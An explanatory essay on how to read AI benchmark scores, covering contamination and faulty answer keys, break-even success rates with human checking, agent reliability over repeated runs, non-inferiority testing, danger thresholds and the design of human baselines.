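# How to judge from benchmark scores whether an AI system is good enough: human baselines, the meaning of scores, and the weighing of incomplete evidence

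## What a benchmark score is, and three questions people ask of it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that testers use to compare AI models. GSM8K, for instance, consists of grade-school math word problems, and a model earns a point when its final answer matches the answer key exactly. The score is usually the percentage of tasks solved, so a model that solves 45 out of 50 problems scores 90%. Companies publish scores when they release a model. Buyers use them to choose between products, and regulators and forecasters use them to judge what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are.

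A model's score depends on several choices the testers make. They write a prompt, the text that sets out the task. A line such as "answer with a single number" can decide whether a correct answer counts. They often run the model inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools and lets it work in many steps. A coding scaffold, for example, lets a model open files, run a program and try again after an error. They also set a compute budget, a limit on how much processing the model may use on a task, such as eight hours of running time.

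Every benchmark also has a floor and a ceiling. The ceiling is the best score any system could get, about 96% if the answer key is wrong on four questions in a hundred. The floor is the score of a system with none of the relevant skill. It depends on the guessing rate, the chance of a right answer without the skill, and is about 50% on yes-or-no questions and 25% on questions with four options. Guessing also raises scores above the floor. A model that can answer 60% of four-option questions will score about 70%, because it guesses right on a quarter of the rest. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, pair the guessing rate with a slip rate, the chance that a test-taker with all the required skills still answers wrongly. They conclude that a score is an inference about ability, because reading ability from it requires assumptions about guesses and slips. In human testing, the usual assumption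 is that errors are random and average out. Jo and Wilson argue that this assumption fails for AI models, whose errors shift systematically with the wording of a question and the settings of the run.

Saturation occurs when the best models score so close to a benchmark's ceiling that their scores no longer distinguish them, as when five models all score between 95% and 96%. Contamination means that test questions or their answers got into a model's training data. A model that can recite the official solution from a question's number alone is contaminated. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score is poor evidence of how a model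 will handle larger numbers.

### How a score moves while the model stays the same

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, puts these dependencies into one line:

*Y* = *h*(*θ*; *p*, *r*, *j*) + *ε*

Here *Y* is the score and *θ* is the capability of a given model at a given date. The function *h* is specific to one version of one benchmark and converts capability into an expected score. That score also depends on the protocol *p* (the prompt and scaffold), the compute budget *r* and the judge *j* (the person, program or AI model that marks the answers). The term *ε* is noise. Costa uses the equation to list what must stay fixed for two scores to be comparable, and does not fit it to data. The list includes the date because companies update models without changing their names, and because a web search next year may find pages that do not exist today.

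An invented example shows how large these effects can be. An insurer tests a model on 200 questions about claims, and the model is the same in every row.

| What the testers change | Right answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First run: short prompt, no tools, small compute budget | 104 of 200 | 52% |
| The prompt now states the answer format | 112 of 200 | 56% |
| A scaffold adds a calculator and web search, with ten times the budget | 138 of 200 | 69% |
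| A new judge accepts answers rounded to the nearest dollar | 144 of 200 | 72% |
| Version 1.1 drops 20 broken questions, all of which the model had failed | 144 of 180 | 80% |
| A year later, web search finds a page with some of the answers | 153 of 180 | 85% |

Of the 33 points between the 52% and 85% scores, 13 come from tools and budget, and the insurer's staff would get them too if they used the same scaffold. Another five come from leakage and would disappear on a fresh claim. Someone who saw the two scores in separate announcements could easily mistake the whole difference for a year of progress.

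### Better, how much better, good enough

People use a benchmark score to answer three questions: which of two systems is better, how much better it is, and whether a system is good enough for a given job (or capable enough to pose a given danger).

Ranking two systems requires scores from the same version of the benchmark, with the same protocol, budget and judge, and an estimate of the noise. On a test of 100 questions, scores of 81% and 78% don't show which system is better, because the standard error of the difference is nearly six points.

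To say how much better one system is than another, we also need a scale on which equal steps mean equal improvements. Percentages rarely provide one. A rise from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of the errors, while a rise from 90% to 95% removes half.

Whether a system is good enough depends on an adequacy threshold, the lowest performance at which a stated use is worthwhile or a stated danger is real. Benchmark data can't set this threshold, because it depends on the use. An accuracy of 95% may be enough for sorting office mail but far too low for calculating drug doses. Judging whether a system is good enough also requires evidence that the test resembles the job, and usually a human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions.

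Scores on Humanity's Last Exam clearly rank models, but what else they show is unclear. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, and the data company Scale AI built the test because models were quickly reaching near-perfect scores on older ones. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, it has 2,500 questions in over 100 subjects, written by nearly 1,000 specialists. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported a best score of 8% in early 2025. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported a score of 74.2%, with tools, for its model Claude Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

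With 2,500 questions, the standard error of the newer score is below one point, so a gap of 66 points clearly shows which system does better on the exam. The size of the improvement is harder to state, because right answers rose about ninefold while wrong answers fell by a factor of about three and a half. The starting score was also low by design, since the organisers rejected questions that the leading models of the time could answer. Guessing can also add to a score. According to Scale Labs, 24% of the questions are multiple choice, and if each had five options, blind guessing on them would earn about 5% on the whole exam. Some of the rise may be due to the tools. The choice of judge is a much smaller concern. Scale AI marks the answers with an AI model and notes that another judge could produce small differences on edge cases, such as how precise a number must be.

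As for adequacy, Phan and colleagues warned at the outset that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but not, by itself, an ability to do autonomous research. A hospital or law firm can tell from the 74.2% that the model has very broad specialist knowledge, but not whether it would handle a patient's file or a contract acceptably, because the exam contains no such work and nobody has established what exam score would suffice.

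### When the test is at fault

All of this assumes that the marking is right. SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of programming ability for two years, shows how badly that assumption can fail. Its 500 tasks come from real repairs to open-source software, and automated tests check whether a model's repair works. OpenAI built the set in 2024 from 1,699 candidate problems, each checked by three experienced engineers, but stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

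OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the reasons. At least six engineers re-examined each of 138 tasks that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct repairs. For example, one test required a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features that nobody had asked for. The faulty tasks come to about 82, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that failed all of these and solved every other task would have scored about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

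Contamination, by contrast, raised scores. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning included a detail from the software's later release notes. Because the two faults shift scores in opposite directions and differ from model to model, no simple correction can make the old scores reliable.

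OpenAI at first recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, found that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some of these have tests so loose that incomplete repairs pass. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten points of the 80.3% must come from broken ones. Broken tasks can explain at most 30 of the 57 points gained, so a large part of the rise came from sound tasks.

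Human experts also make mistakes in answer keys. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, most of which a world expert could solve in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. The first marking had counted several more of its answers as wrong, but when the physicists who had written those problems looked again, they found subtle mistakes in their own solutions. In every such case, the model's answer agreed with the corrected one. Rechecking the answers marked wrong catches an error in the key only when the model's answer differs from the key. It also becomes more important as models improve, because a few wrong keys hardly matter when a model fails half the questions but can account for most of the remaining "failures" when its score is nearly perfect.

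The same test shows that a short benchmark can do little to rank the leading systems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 of the 50 problems, and Astra solved those 46 and three more, so the comparison rests on three problems and a single run of each system. If the two were equally able, three problems that only one of them solved would all go to the same system one time in four. Without web search, both solved 46.

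### What reviews of benchmarks have found

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks published between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so most published rankings on these benchmarks lacked the noise estimate that a ranking requires. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, but the review predates most current tests of long, multi-step work, which may be more realistic.

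*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation in 60 text benchmarks. For each benchmark, it divides the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. The smaller the result, the closer the saturation index is to 1. The index was high (0.7 or more) on 29 benchmarks, including 14 where it was very high (0.9 or more). Benchmarks with larger test sets were less saturated, and older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, but only four benchmarks in the sample did so.

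The count of 29 depends heavily on how the index treats test size. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of 1,000 questions as if it had about 32. If the top five models on such a test score between 90% and 92%, the index is 0.93; with all 1,000 questions at full weight, it would be 0.09. When they applied full weighting, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the order from most to least saturated barely changed. They also distinguish saturation from what they call stagnation, where the top models score close together but well below the ceiling. A cluster at 40% may mean that the test is noisy or that current models share a weakness, but the models have not mastered the task in either case.

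### Why the evidence is sparse

Even among sound benchmarks, most pairs of model and benchmark have no score. Developers choose which tests to report, and Akhtar and colleagues counted 190 different benchmarks across 61 developers' documents. Independent testers fill in only some of the gaps. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, took a snapshot of a leaderboard on which one firm, Artificial Analysis, runs every test itself. The leaderboard listed 548 configurations, each a model at one effort setting, and only 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks that Zhu studied. The gaps were largest for tests of paid professional work and multi-step tool use, which are the most relevant to buyers' decisions.

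Benchmarks also run out of useful questions as models improve. Esposito and Zhang (2026) observe in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that a question separates two models only if its difficulty is near their ability, because both pass an easier question and fail a much harder one. Better models therefore require harder questions, which fewer experts can write, so each informative question costs more. The paper's economic model assumes this rising cost, but the assumption is plausible given how much expert labour went into SWE-bench Verified and how many faults remained.

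Long tasks are expensive to run as well as to write. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which tests AI agents on whole pieces of physics research, GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting averaged 1.73 hours and $26.91 per task, and the most expensive 5% of its runs each cost more than $90. At that average, running one model five times on each of 100 tasks, enough to roughly estimate the noise, would cost about $13,500. The shorter problems in TheoPhysEval cost about $2.30 each with the same model, but Chandra and colleagues still ran each system only once to save time and money.

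## What "good enough" has to mean

Whether a system is good enough for a use also depends on the consequences of its errors, the effort needed to check for them, and the next best option. A change in any of these can move the threshold even if the benchmark score stays the same. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make a similar point about AI agents, systems that act through tools over many steps. An agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant when a person reviews its work before it takes effect, but unacceptable when it works alone.

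A complete threshold statement names:

- the system, including its version, scaffold and compute budget
- the tasks, and the proportions in which they will arrive
- what counts as success, and who judges it
- the kinds of error, and what each one costs
- who checks the output, what share of the errors they catch, and what the checking costs
- what would happen without the system
- the lowest acceptable success rate, and how strong the evidence for it must be

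An insurer might write that version 4 of a model, with a calculator and web search, may settle windscreen claims without review if a test shows with 95% confidence that it settles at least 88% of them correctly. The test would use last year's claims, and two senior adjusters would judge which settlements were correct. The insurer would also state the costs of overpaying, of underpaying and of having adjusters do the work instead.

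The mix of tasks and the kinds of error matter, and a single accuracy figure can hide both. Jo and Wilson give the example of a program that detects a rare disease. If one patient in a thousand has the disease, a program that always answers "healthy" is right 99.9% of the time but useless. The threshold for such a program should set a minimum detection rate and a maximum false-alarm rate for the population in which doctors will use it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) likewise keeps its measures separate and recommends setting the minimum for each before the test runs begin. Otherwise, a buyer who has seen a score of 86% could easily decide that 85% is enough.

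### The break-even success rate

Some of these items fit into a short formula. Let *p* be the probability that the AI system gets a task right, *V* the value of a correct result, *L* the loss from an error that nobody detects, and *c* the cost of running the system. Let *B* be the net value of giving the task to a person instead. Delegating to the AI pays if

*pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *c* ≥ *B*

and solving for *p* gives the break-even success rate:

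*p*\* = (*B* + *c* + *L*) / (*V* + *L*)

Suppose a correct result is worth $100 and the AI costs $5 per task, while a person costs $60 and succeeds 99% of the time. If an undetected error costs $400, the person's net value is $99 − $4 − $60 = $35, and the AI's break-even success rate, *p*\*, is 440/500, or 88%. If an error costs $2,000, the person's net value falls to $19 and *p*\* rises to 2,024/2,100, or about 96.4%.

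| AI success rate | Net value per task, error costs $400 (person: $35) | Net value per task, error costs $2,000 (person: $19) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −$105 | −$745 |
| 80% | −$5 | −$325 |
| 86% | $25 | −$199 |
| 90% | $45 | −$115 |
| 97% | $80 | $32 |

Raising the score from 60% to 80% halves the errors but crosses neither threshold, so the system still loses money even when errors are cheap. Raising it from 86% to 90% removes less than a third of the errors but crosses the first threshold, which changes the decision. A large relative improvement is therefore little evidence that a system is good enough until someone has worked out where the threshold is.

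Writing out the person's net value makes the formula easier to read. If the person succeeds at rate *h* and costs *H*, then

*p*\* = *h* − (*H* − *c*) / (*V* + *L*)

The AI's success rate can be lower than the person's by at most the money it saves divided by the amount at stake. Here it saves $55, so its rate can be 11 percentage points lower when $500 is at stake, but only 2.6 points lower when $2,100 is at stake. When errors are expensive and hard to catch, the AI has to succeed almost as often as the person. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, notes that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating.

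The next best option can matter as much as the stakes. If the task would otherwise go undone because no qualified person is available, *B* is zero and the threshold for the $400 case drops from 88% to 81%. A system that succeeds 84% of the time is therefore worth using in a town without a specialist but not in a city that has one.

The formula's weakest input is usually *L*, because it is an average. If 99 of every 100 errors cost $100 each and the other costs $30,000, the average is about $400, and three-quarters of that comes from the rare $30,000 error. A test of 100 tasks that produced a dozen errors would probably not include one of these.

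### When checking lowers the threshold

The calculation so far assumes that nobody looks at the output. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, use a model of the same form and add a worker who checks the AI's results, catches some share *d* of its errors and redoes those tasks. If a check costs *k*, the gain from checking one task, which they call the verification surplus, is

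(1 − *p*) × *d* × [(*V* + *L*)*h* − *H*] − *k*

The expression in square brackets is the value of catching one error, which in the $400 case is 500 × 0.99 − 60, or $435. A checker who catches 90% of errors at $10 per task lowers the break-even rate from 88% to about 54% in the $400 case, and from 96.4% to about 77% in the $2,000 case.

Checking lowers the threshold only if it saves more than it costs at the old threshold, a success rate of 88%. At that rate, the checker would catch about 11 errors in every 100 tasks, which saves $47 per task. A check that costs more than $47 would therefore raise the threshold. A $10 check would also raise it if the checker caught fewer than about 19% of the errors. Checking saves less as the system improves, and above a success rate of about 97.4% the $10 check costs more than it saves.

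Two of the model's assumptions can make checking look more effective than it is. The model assumes that checkers never reject good work and redo it needlessly, and it treats their detection rate as known, although people check less carefully when they are tired or busy. Huang and colleagues add that the worker makes the effort to check while the employer bears much of the loss from errors, so a rational worker may check too little. In their model, a very small difference in checking skill can move a worker from careful checking to none. An employer should therefore measure the detection rate on an ordinary working day, with the staff who will do the checking.

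An organisation can also let the AI work alone on part of a job. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, studied questions about financial reports, where one AI component wrote answers and another scored them. High-scoring answers went out without review and the rest went to a human expert. Experts graded a sample of the answers that each candidate cut-off rule would have released, and a rule qualified only if the grades gave strong evidence that fewer than 5% of its released answers were wrong. As the expert grades accumulated, the share of questions that the AI could handle alone rose from 2.5% to 24.2%, with errors in about 1.2% of the released answers. Simpler rules that released answers with consistently high scores either broke the 5% limit or released at most 1.3% of answers. The system was good enough for only about a quarter of the job, and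 identifying that quarter required the expert grades.

### Long chains and repeated runs

The more steps a job has, the more reliable each step must be. If a job has *n* steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *s*, the whole job succeeds with probability *sⁿ*. At 99% per step, the chance that the whole job succeeds falls below one half at 69 steps. To reach the 88% threshold over 20 steps, each step must succeed 99.4% of the time. To reach the 96.4% threshold, each must succeed 99.8% of the time.

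Real agents depart from this arithmetic because they can repair mistakes, and because one early mistake can spoil everything after it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The paper also traces errors through 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The typical error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents recover, but it suggests that agents could have saved many of these runs by making better use of information they already had.

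In a related model, an agent has the same risk of failing in each minute of work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that such a model could use an agent's success rate at one task length to predict the lengths at which it would succeed 90% or 99% of the time. Under this model, an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 52 seconds. Ord has since concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of success against task length cannot show whether it does. Tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve as a declining risk. A buyer who needs a 99% success rate should therefore test the agent on tasks where it succeeds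 about 99% of the time, rather than extrapolate from tasks where it succeeds half the time.

Average success also differs from success on every run. Two agents might both average 90%. One has a 90% chance on every task, so its chance of succeeding eight times in a row on a given task is only 43%. The other always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth, so it succeeds eight times in a row on 90% of tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows why the average doesn't distinguish such agents, and why the chance of *k* straight successes must be calculated for each task before averaging. The difference matters to a buyer because the first agent's user can often fix a failure by trying again, if someone notices it, while the second agent's user can learn which tasks to give to a person.

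Actual agents fall between these extremes. Zhao reports that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Even so, requiring success in all four of four runs reduced the length of task that agents could complete half the time by a factor of 2.3 to 2.4. Scores on the coding benchmark *SWE Atlas* (2026) fell by a factor of two to three when all three runs had to succeed instead of at least one.

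Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times per task on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy had risen much more. Part of that gap may come from how they measure consistency. Their score is highest when an agent always succeeds or always fails, and zero when it succeeds half the time, so an agent that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time becomes more useful but gets a lower consistency score.

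A better average can also hide losses on particular tasks. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after extra training on 104 banking-support tasks. Its average success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, but its measured rate fell on 28 of the tasks. Some of those falls are noise, since fewer than half of all the changes, up or down, were statistically significant. A bank that mostly handles the tasks that got worse would still need to see the results for each task.

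### How many trials it takes

Showing that failures are rare takes many trials. If the true failure rate is *q*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *q* at which that chance falls to 5%, and it is about 3/*n*. Medical researchers know this as the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After thirty trials without a failure, the upper bound is still about 10%.

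Ruling out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to 473. With no failures, 99% confidence takes 459 trials. The thresholds in the worked example need fewer trials at 95% confidence, with 24 straight successes enough for the 88% threshold and 82 for the 96.4% one.

A test that allows no failures can also reject good systems. A system that fails once in 200 tasks, half the permitted rate, would complete 299 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. Failing such a test therefore doesn't show that a system is inadequate. A larger test that allows a few failures would be fairer.

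The rule fails when the trials are alike. Three hundred runs of three tasks give much evidence about those tasks but very little about a fourth. Three hundred insurance claims from one hailstorm have the same weakness. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and found that treating all 400 runs as separate tasks made the standard error about 2.9 times too small. More runs could not remove the remaining uncertainty, which came from having only 20 tasks.

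Mislabelled trials can make a system look worse or better than it is. If 2% of the answer keys are wrong, even a perfect system will appear to fail about 2% of the time, so no number of trials can show that its failure rate is below 1%. If the marking misses a third of real failures, 299 trials with no recorded failure rule out only failure rates above 1.5%. Such errors can be common. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24. A system that passes all 26 could still have a failure rate as high as about 11%.

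### Non-inferiority: close enough to the alternative

Medicine has a standard method for showing that a new treatment is acceptably close to an established one. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers decide in advance on a margin, which is the largest loss of benefit they would accept. They assume that the new treatment is worse by at least that margin, and reject that assumption only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies on the acceptable side of the margin.

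The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US drug regulator, illustrates this with reteplase, a drug that dissolves clots after a heart attack. Earlier trials had shown that the existing drug, streptokinase, reduced deaths by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower confidence bound of 2.1. A new drug had to keep at least half of the 2.1 points, so the trial had to rule out 1.05 points more deaths than with streptokinase. It did, and the FDA approved reteplase.

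A treatment can be shown to be worse than another and still count as non-inferior, if the difference is within the margin. If the interval for extra deaths had run from 0.2 to 0.8 points, the trial would have shown both that reteplase was worse than streptokinase and that it was close enough. Finding "no significant difference" does not show non-inferiority. If an AI system and a group of experts each attempt 40 tasks and both succeed about 90% of the time, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 13 points either way, which is too wide even for the 11-point margin in the $400 example. The break-even formula gives such a margin as the cost saving divided by the stakes.

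Careless measurement tends to hide real differences between treatments, which makes a new drug more likely to pass a non-inferiority trial, whereas in an ordinary trial it makes the drug more likely to fail. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) therefore says researchers should show that their trial could have detected a difference if one existed. AI comparisons need the same safeguard, because almost any system will look as good as an expert if the tasks are so easy that everyone passes or if the graders can't tell good work from bad. The guideline adds that meeting the margin does not by itself show that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks.

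### Is matching people necessary, or sufficient?

People often treat human performance as the natural threshold. Medicine has counterexamples in both directions.

An AI system can be good enough without matching the established option. *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials* notes that a treatment 90% or even 50% as effective as the standard one may be valuable in some circumstances, such as when it is safer or cheaper. The same reasoning applies to AI that saves scarce labour. In Sweden, the MASAI trial compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with the usual reading by two radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an early analysis of 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and the researchers reported it as evidence that detection had not declined. That finding was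 useful because the AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. For a saving that large, a health service could reasonably accept slightly lower detection, although this trial gave no sign that it would have to.

Matching human performance isn't sufficient either. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* compared several ways of reading mammograms. AI working alone missed 85 cancers, against 144 for the usual double reading. It also produced 4,097 false positives, far more than double reading, and added 1.35 million Singapore dollars to total costs. Using AI to assist human readers had the best economic profile. AI alone may still be worth its price to a health service that puts a high value on each extra cancer found, but missing fewer cancers than people do isn't enough to justify choosing it when AI-assisted reading is also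 an option.

Some uses require far higher reliability than humans achieve. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate through trials alone would take three billion hours without such an error, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers therefore have to support such a claim with analysis of the design and its possible failures as well as tests.

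### Showing a danger and ruling one out

Evidence can show the presence of danger by establishing that a system is above the danger threshold, or rule danger out by establishing that the system is below it.

The two call for different tests. One well-documented success at a dangerous task shows that the system can do it. A failure shows only that the system did not succeed with that prompt, scaffold and budget. When a drug trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. For AI, thoroughness means giving the system the tools, time and skilled help that someone determined to misuse it would have. Carelessness in a danger test, such as a broken scaffold, can make the system look safe, just as carelessness in a non-inferiority trial can make a worse treatment look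 acceptable.

What a result shows also depends on the test's difficulty. Tasks easier than the dangerous one can help rule out the danger, since a system that can't do an essential early step can't complete the whole task. Passing them shows little. If a system passes a test at least as hard as the dangerous task, that is evidence that it has the dangerous capability, but failing doesn't rule the capability out. As models improve and pass the easier tests, those tests can no longer be used to rule out the danger, even if nobody has shown that it exists.

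How often a system must succeed also depends on its use. A business needs an agent to succeed every time, while a misuser who can recognise a success may need only one. Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts and all fail. By the rule of three, they still can't exclude a success rate of 0.3% per attempt. At that rate, a misuser making 1,000 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time.

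How much evidence is enough depends on how much harm or expense each of the two possible mistakes would cause. Let *q* be the probability that the danger is real, *H* the harm from wrongly treating the system as safe, and *A* the cost of needless precautions. Precautions that would prevent the harm are worthwhile when *q* is greater than *A*/(*A* + *H*). If needless precautions cost $10 million and the harm would cost $990 million, this threshold is 1%. Dropping the precautions is then justified only if the evidence puts the probability below 1%, so a lack of evidence is a reason to keep them. If the two costs were equal, the threshold would be 50%.

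A clean test result may fall well short of such a standard. Suppose that experts initially put the probability of danger at 20%, and that the test would expose a real danger 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. After a clean result, the probability of danger is still 4.8%. To get it below 1%, the test would have to expose a real danger at least 96% of the time. Companies set danger thresholds in their own safety policies, but a threshold alone doesn't determine who must prove which side of it a system falls on. Drug regulators do assign the burden of proof. The FDA justifies its cautious margins by the harm to public health from wrongly concluding that a drug works, so doubt counts against the manufacturer.

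## Comparing AI with people: which people, and under what conditions

To apply the break-even formula, a buyer needs to know how often a person would succeed at the task, and a human baseline provides that number. A model's score is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Solving 10% of the problems on a test is impressive if specialists solve 5%, but poor if beginners solve 90%. *Best Practice* uses the same 10% figure to explain what baselines are for, and says they should be statistically robust. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the US, the UK and the EU.

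Ranking two models doesn't require a human baseline. A baseline does help show how much better one model is, because a rise from 30% to 70% means more if it takes a model past most specialists than if beginners already score 80%. Baselines help most in judging whether a system is good enough, provided that testers measure the right people. An insurer needs to know how well its own adjusters handle its own claims, with their usual software and at their usual pace. Someone assessing a danger needs to know what a person who might misuse the AI could already do without it.

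Only about a third of the benchmark papers reviewed by Bean and colleagues presented a human baseline. Some comparisons assume the human score instead of measuring it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) has a chart that shows human performance at 100% for office tasks and household chores, with a note that people routinely do such things. But people make mistakes in routine work, so an AI system that scored 95% might do better than they do.

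### Faults in existing baselines

*Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) draws on measurement theory and research on AI evaluation to recommend how testers should design, carry out and report human baselines. The paper turns these recommendations into a checklist and uses it to review 115 existing baselines. It concludes that current methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and models robustly, although developers often claim "super-human" performance. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), which Wei co-wrote, lists the faults that such reviews keep finding: samples that are small or made up of whoever was easy to recruit, different questions for people and models, and no estimate of uncertainty.

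*TASE* (2025), a test of fine-grained language skills in Chinese, English and Korean, used only three university-educated native speakers of each language for its human baseline. They answered 200 questions, while the models answered 1,000. The paper includes a statistical check that the 200 questions represent the full set, and treats the human result as a gold standard. But the larger uncertainty comes from having so few people. If three people score 85%, 90% and 95%, the 95% confidence interval for the average of people like them runs from about 78% to 100%. If the three differ in skill, giving them more questions would hardly narrow that interval.

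Better reporting would at least let readers see such weaknesses. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological danger, asks developers to report the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. It also asks for the human scores, the resources participants could use and any differences between the human and AI tests. Developers without a human baseline are asked to explain why a comparison would be inappropriate or infeasible, and to offer another reference point, such as expert judgement.

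### Choices that move a baseline

Two groups of people can get different scores on the same test. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked people and models whether the word "they" referred to one person or several. Native English speakers recruited online got about 69% right, and local students, who spoke English as a second language, got 80.8%. A model that scored 75% would do better than the first group but worse than the second. Online workers who claimed expertise in English did no better than the rest (68.5% against 69.0%), perhaps because the recruitment site had not made clear that "English language" meant linguistics. The researchers wanted to compare models with student assistants, so they judged the online workers an unsuitable control group.

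Testers also choose whether to report the average person's score, the best person's score, or the share of tasks that at least one person solved. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in choosing research experiments, has at least two experts attempt each task and uses the best attempt as its baseline. This is a demanding standard, because an AI system exactly as able as the experts would beat the better of two attempts only a third of the time, and the best of eight only a ninth of the time. Pooling raises the baseline even more. If ten people each solve a random half of the tasks, the best of them will probably score a little over 50%, but about 99.9% of the tasks will have been solved by at least one of the ten. The pooled figure is useful for checking that people can do the tasks and the test is fair, but an employer who hires one of these people should expect a score of about 50%.

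Effort depends on pay and preparation. *TasteVal* used 24 experts with research experience directly related to their tasks and paid each of them for 4 to 16 hours of reading before they started. An online worker on a flat fee has less reason to try hard. Time limits also matter because people and models use time differently. A model may finish in minutes and gain little from another hour, while a person may need most of that hour to understand the problem.

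It is harder to decide whether people in a baseline should be allowed to use AI, since many professionals now work with it. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can build AI agents for business tasks, had two people attempt each task with a soft limit of four hours. They could use an AI coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that the competing agent used. The baseline measures a person with AI, and the stronger of the two attempts beat the agent on most tasks. *TasteVal* gave its experts an AI coder but barred AI help with designing experiments and interpreting results, the skills it was testing. An employer whose staff already use AI should compare an autonomous agent with staff who have it, while a researcher comparing the abilities of people and models should restrict people's use of AI.

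People and models should also answer the same questions, or random samples from the same set, and testers should count failures the same way for both. Suppose ten engineers attempt a repair. Four give up, and five of the remaining six succeed. The success rate is 50% if testers count everyone and 83% if they count only those who finished. METR, which times skilled people on its tasks, also has to decide how to treat failed attempts. *AppSci-Bench* compares each human attempt with the average of three successful builds by the agent, so a failed build would not lower the agent's score.

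### GPQA: experts and non-experts

GPQA is a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote to be hard to answer by searching the web. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts who held or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field scored 65%. Highly skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, only nine points above blind guessing, even with unrestricted web access and an average of more than half an hour per question. OpenAI later reported that GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out in November 2023. That was slightly above the non-experts' score and far below the experts'.

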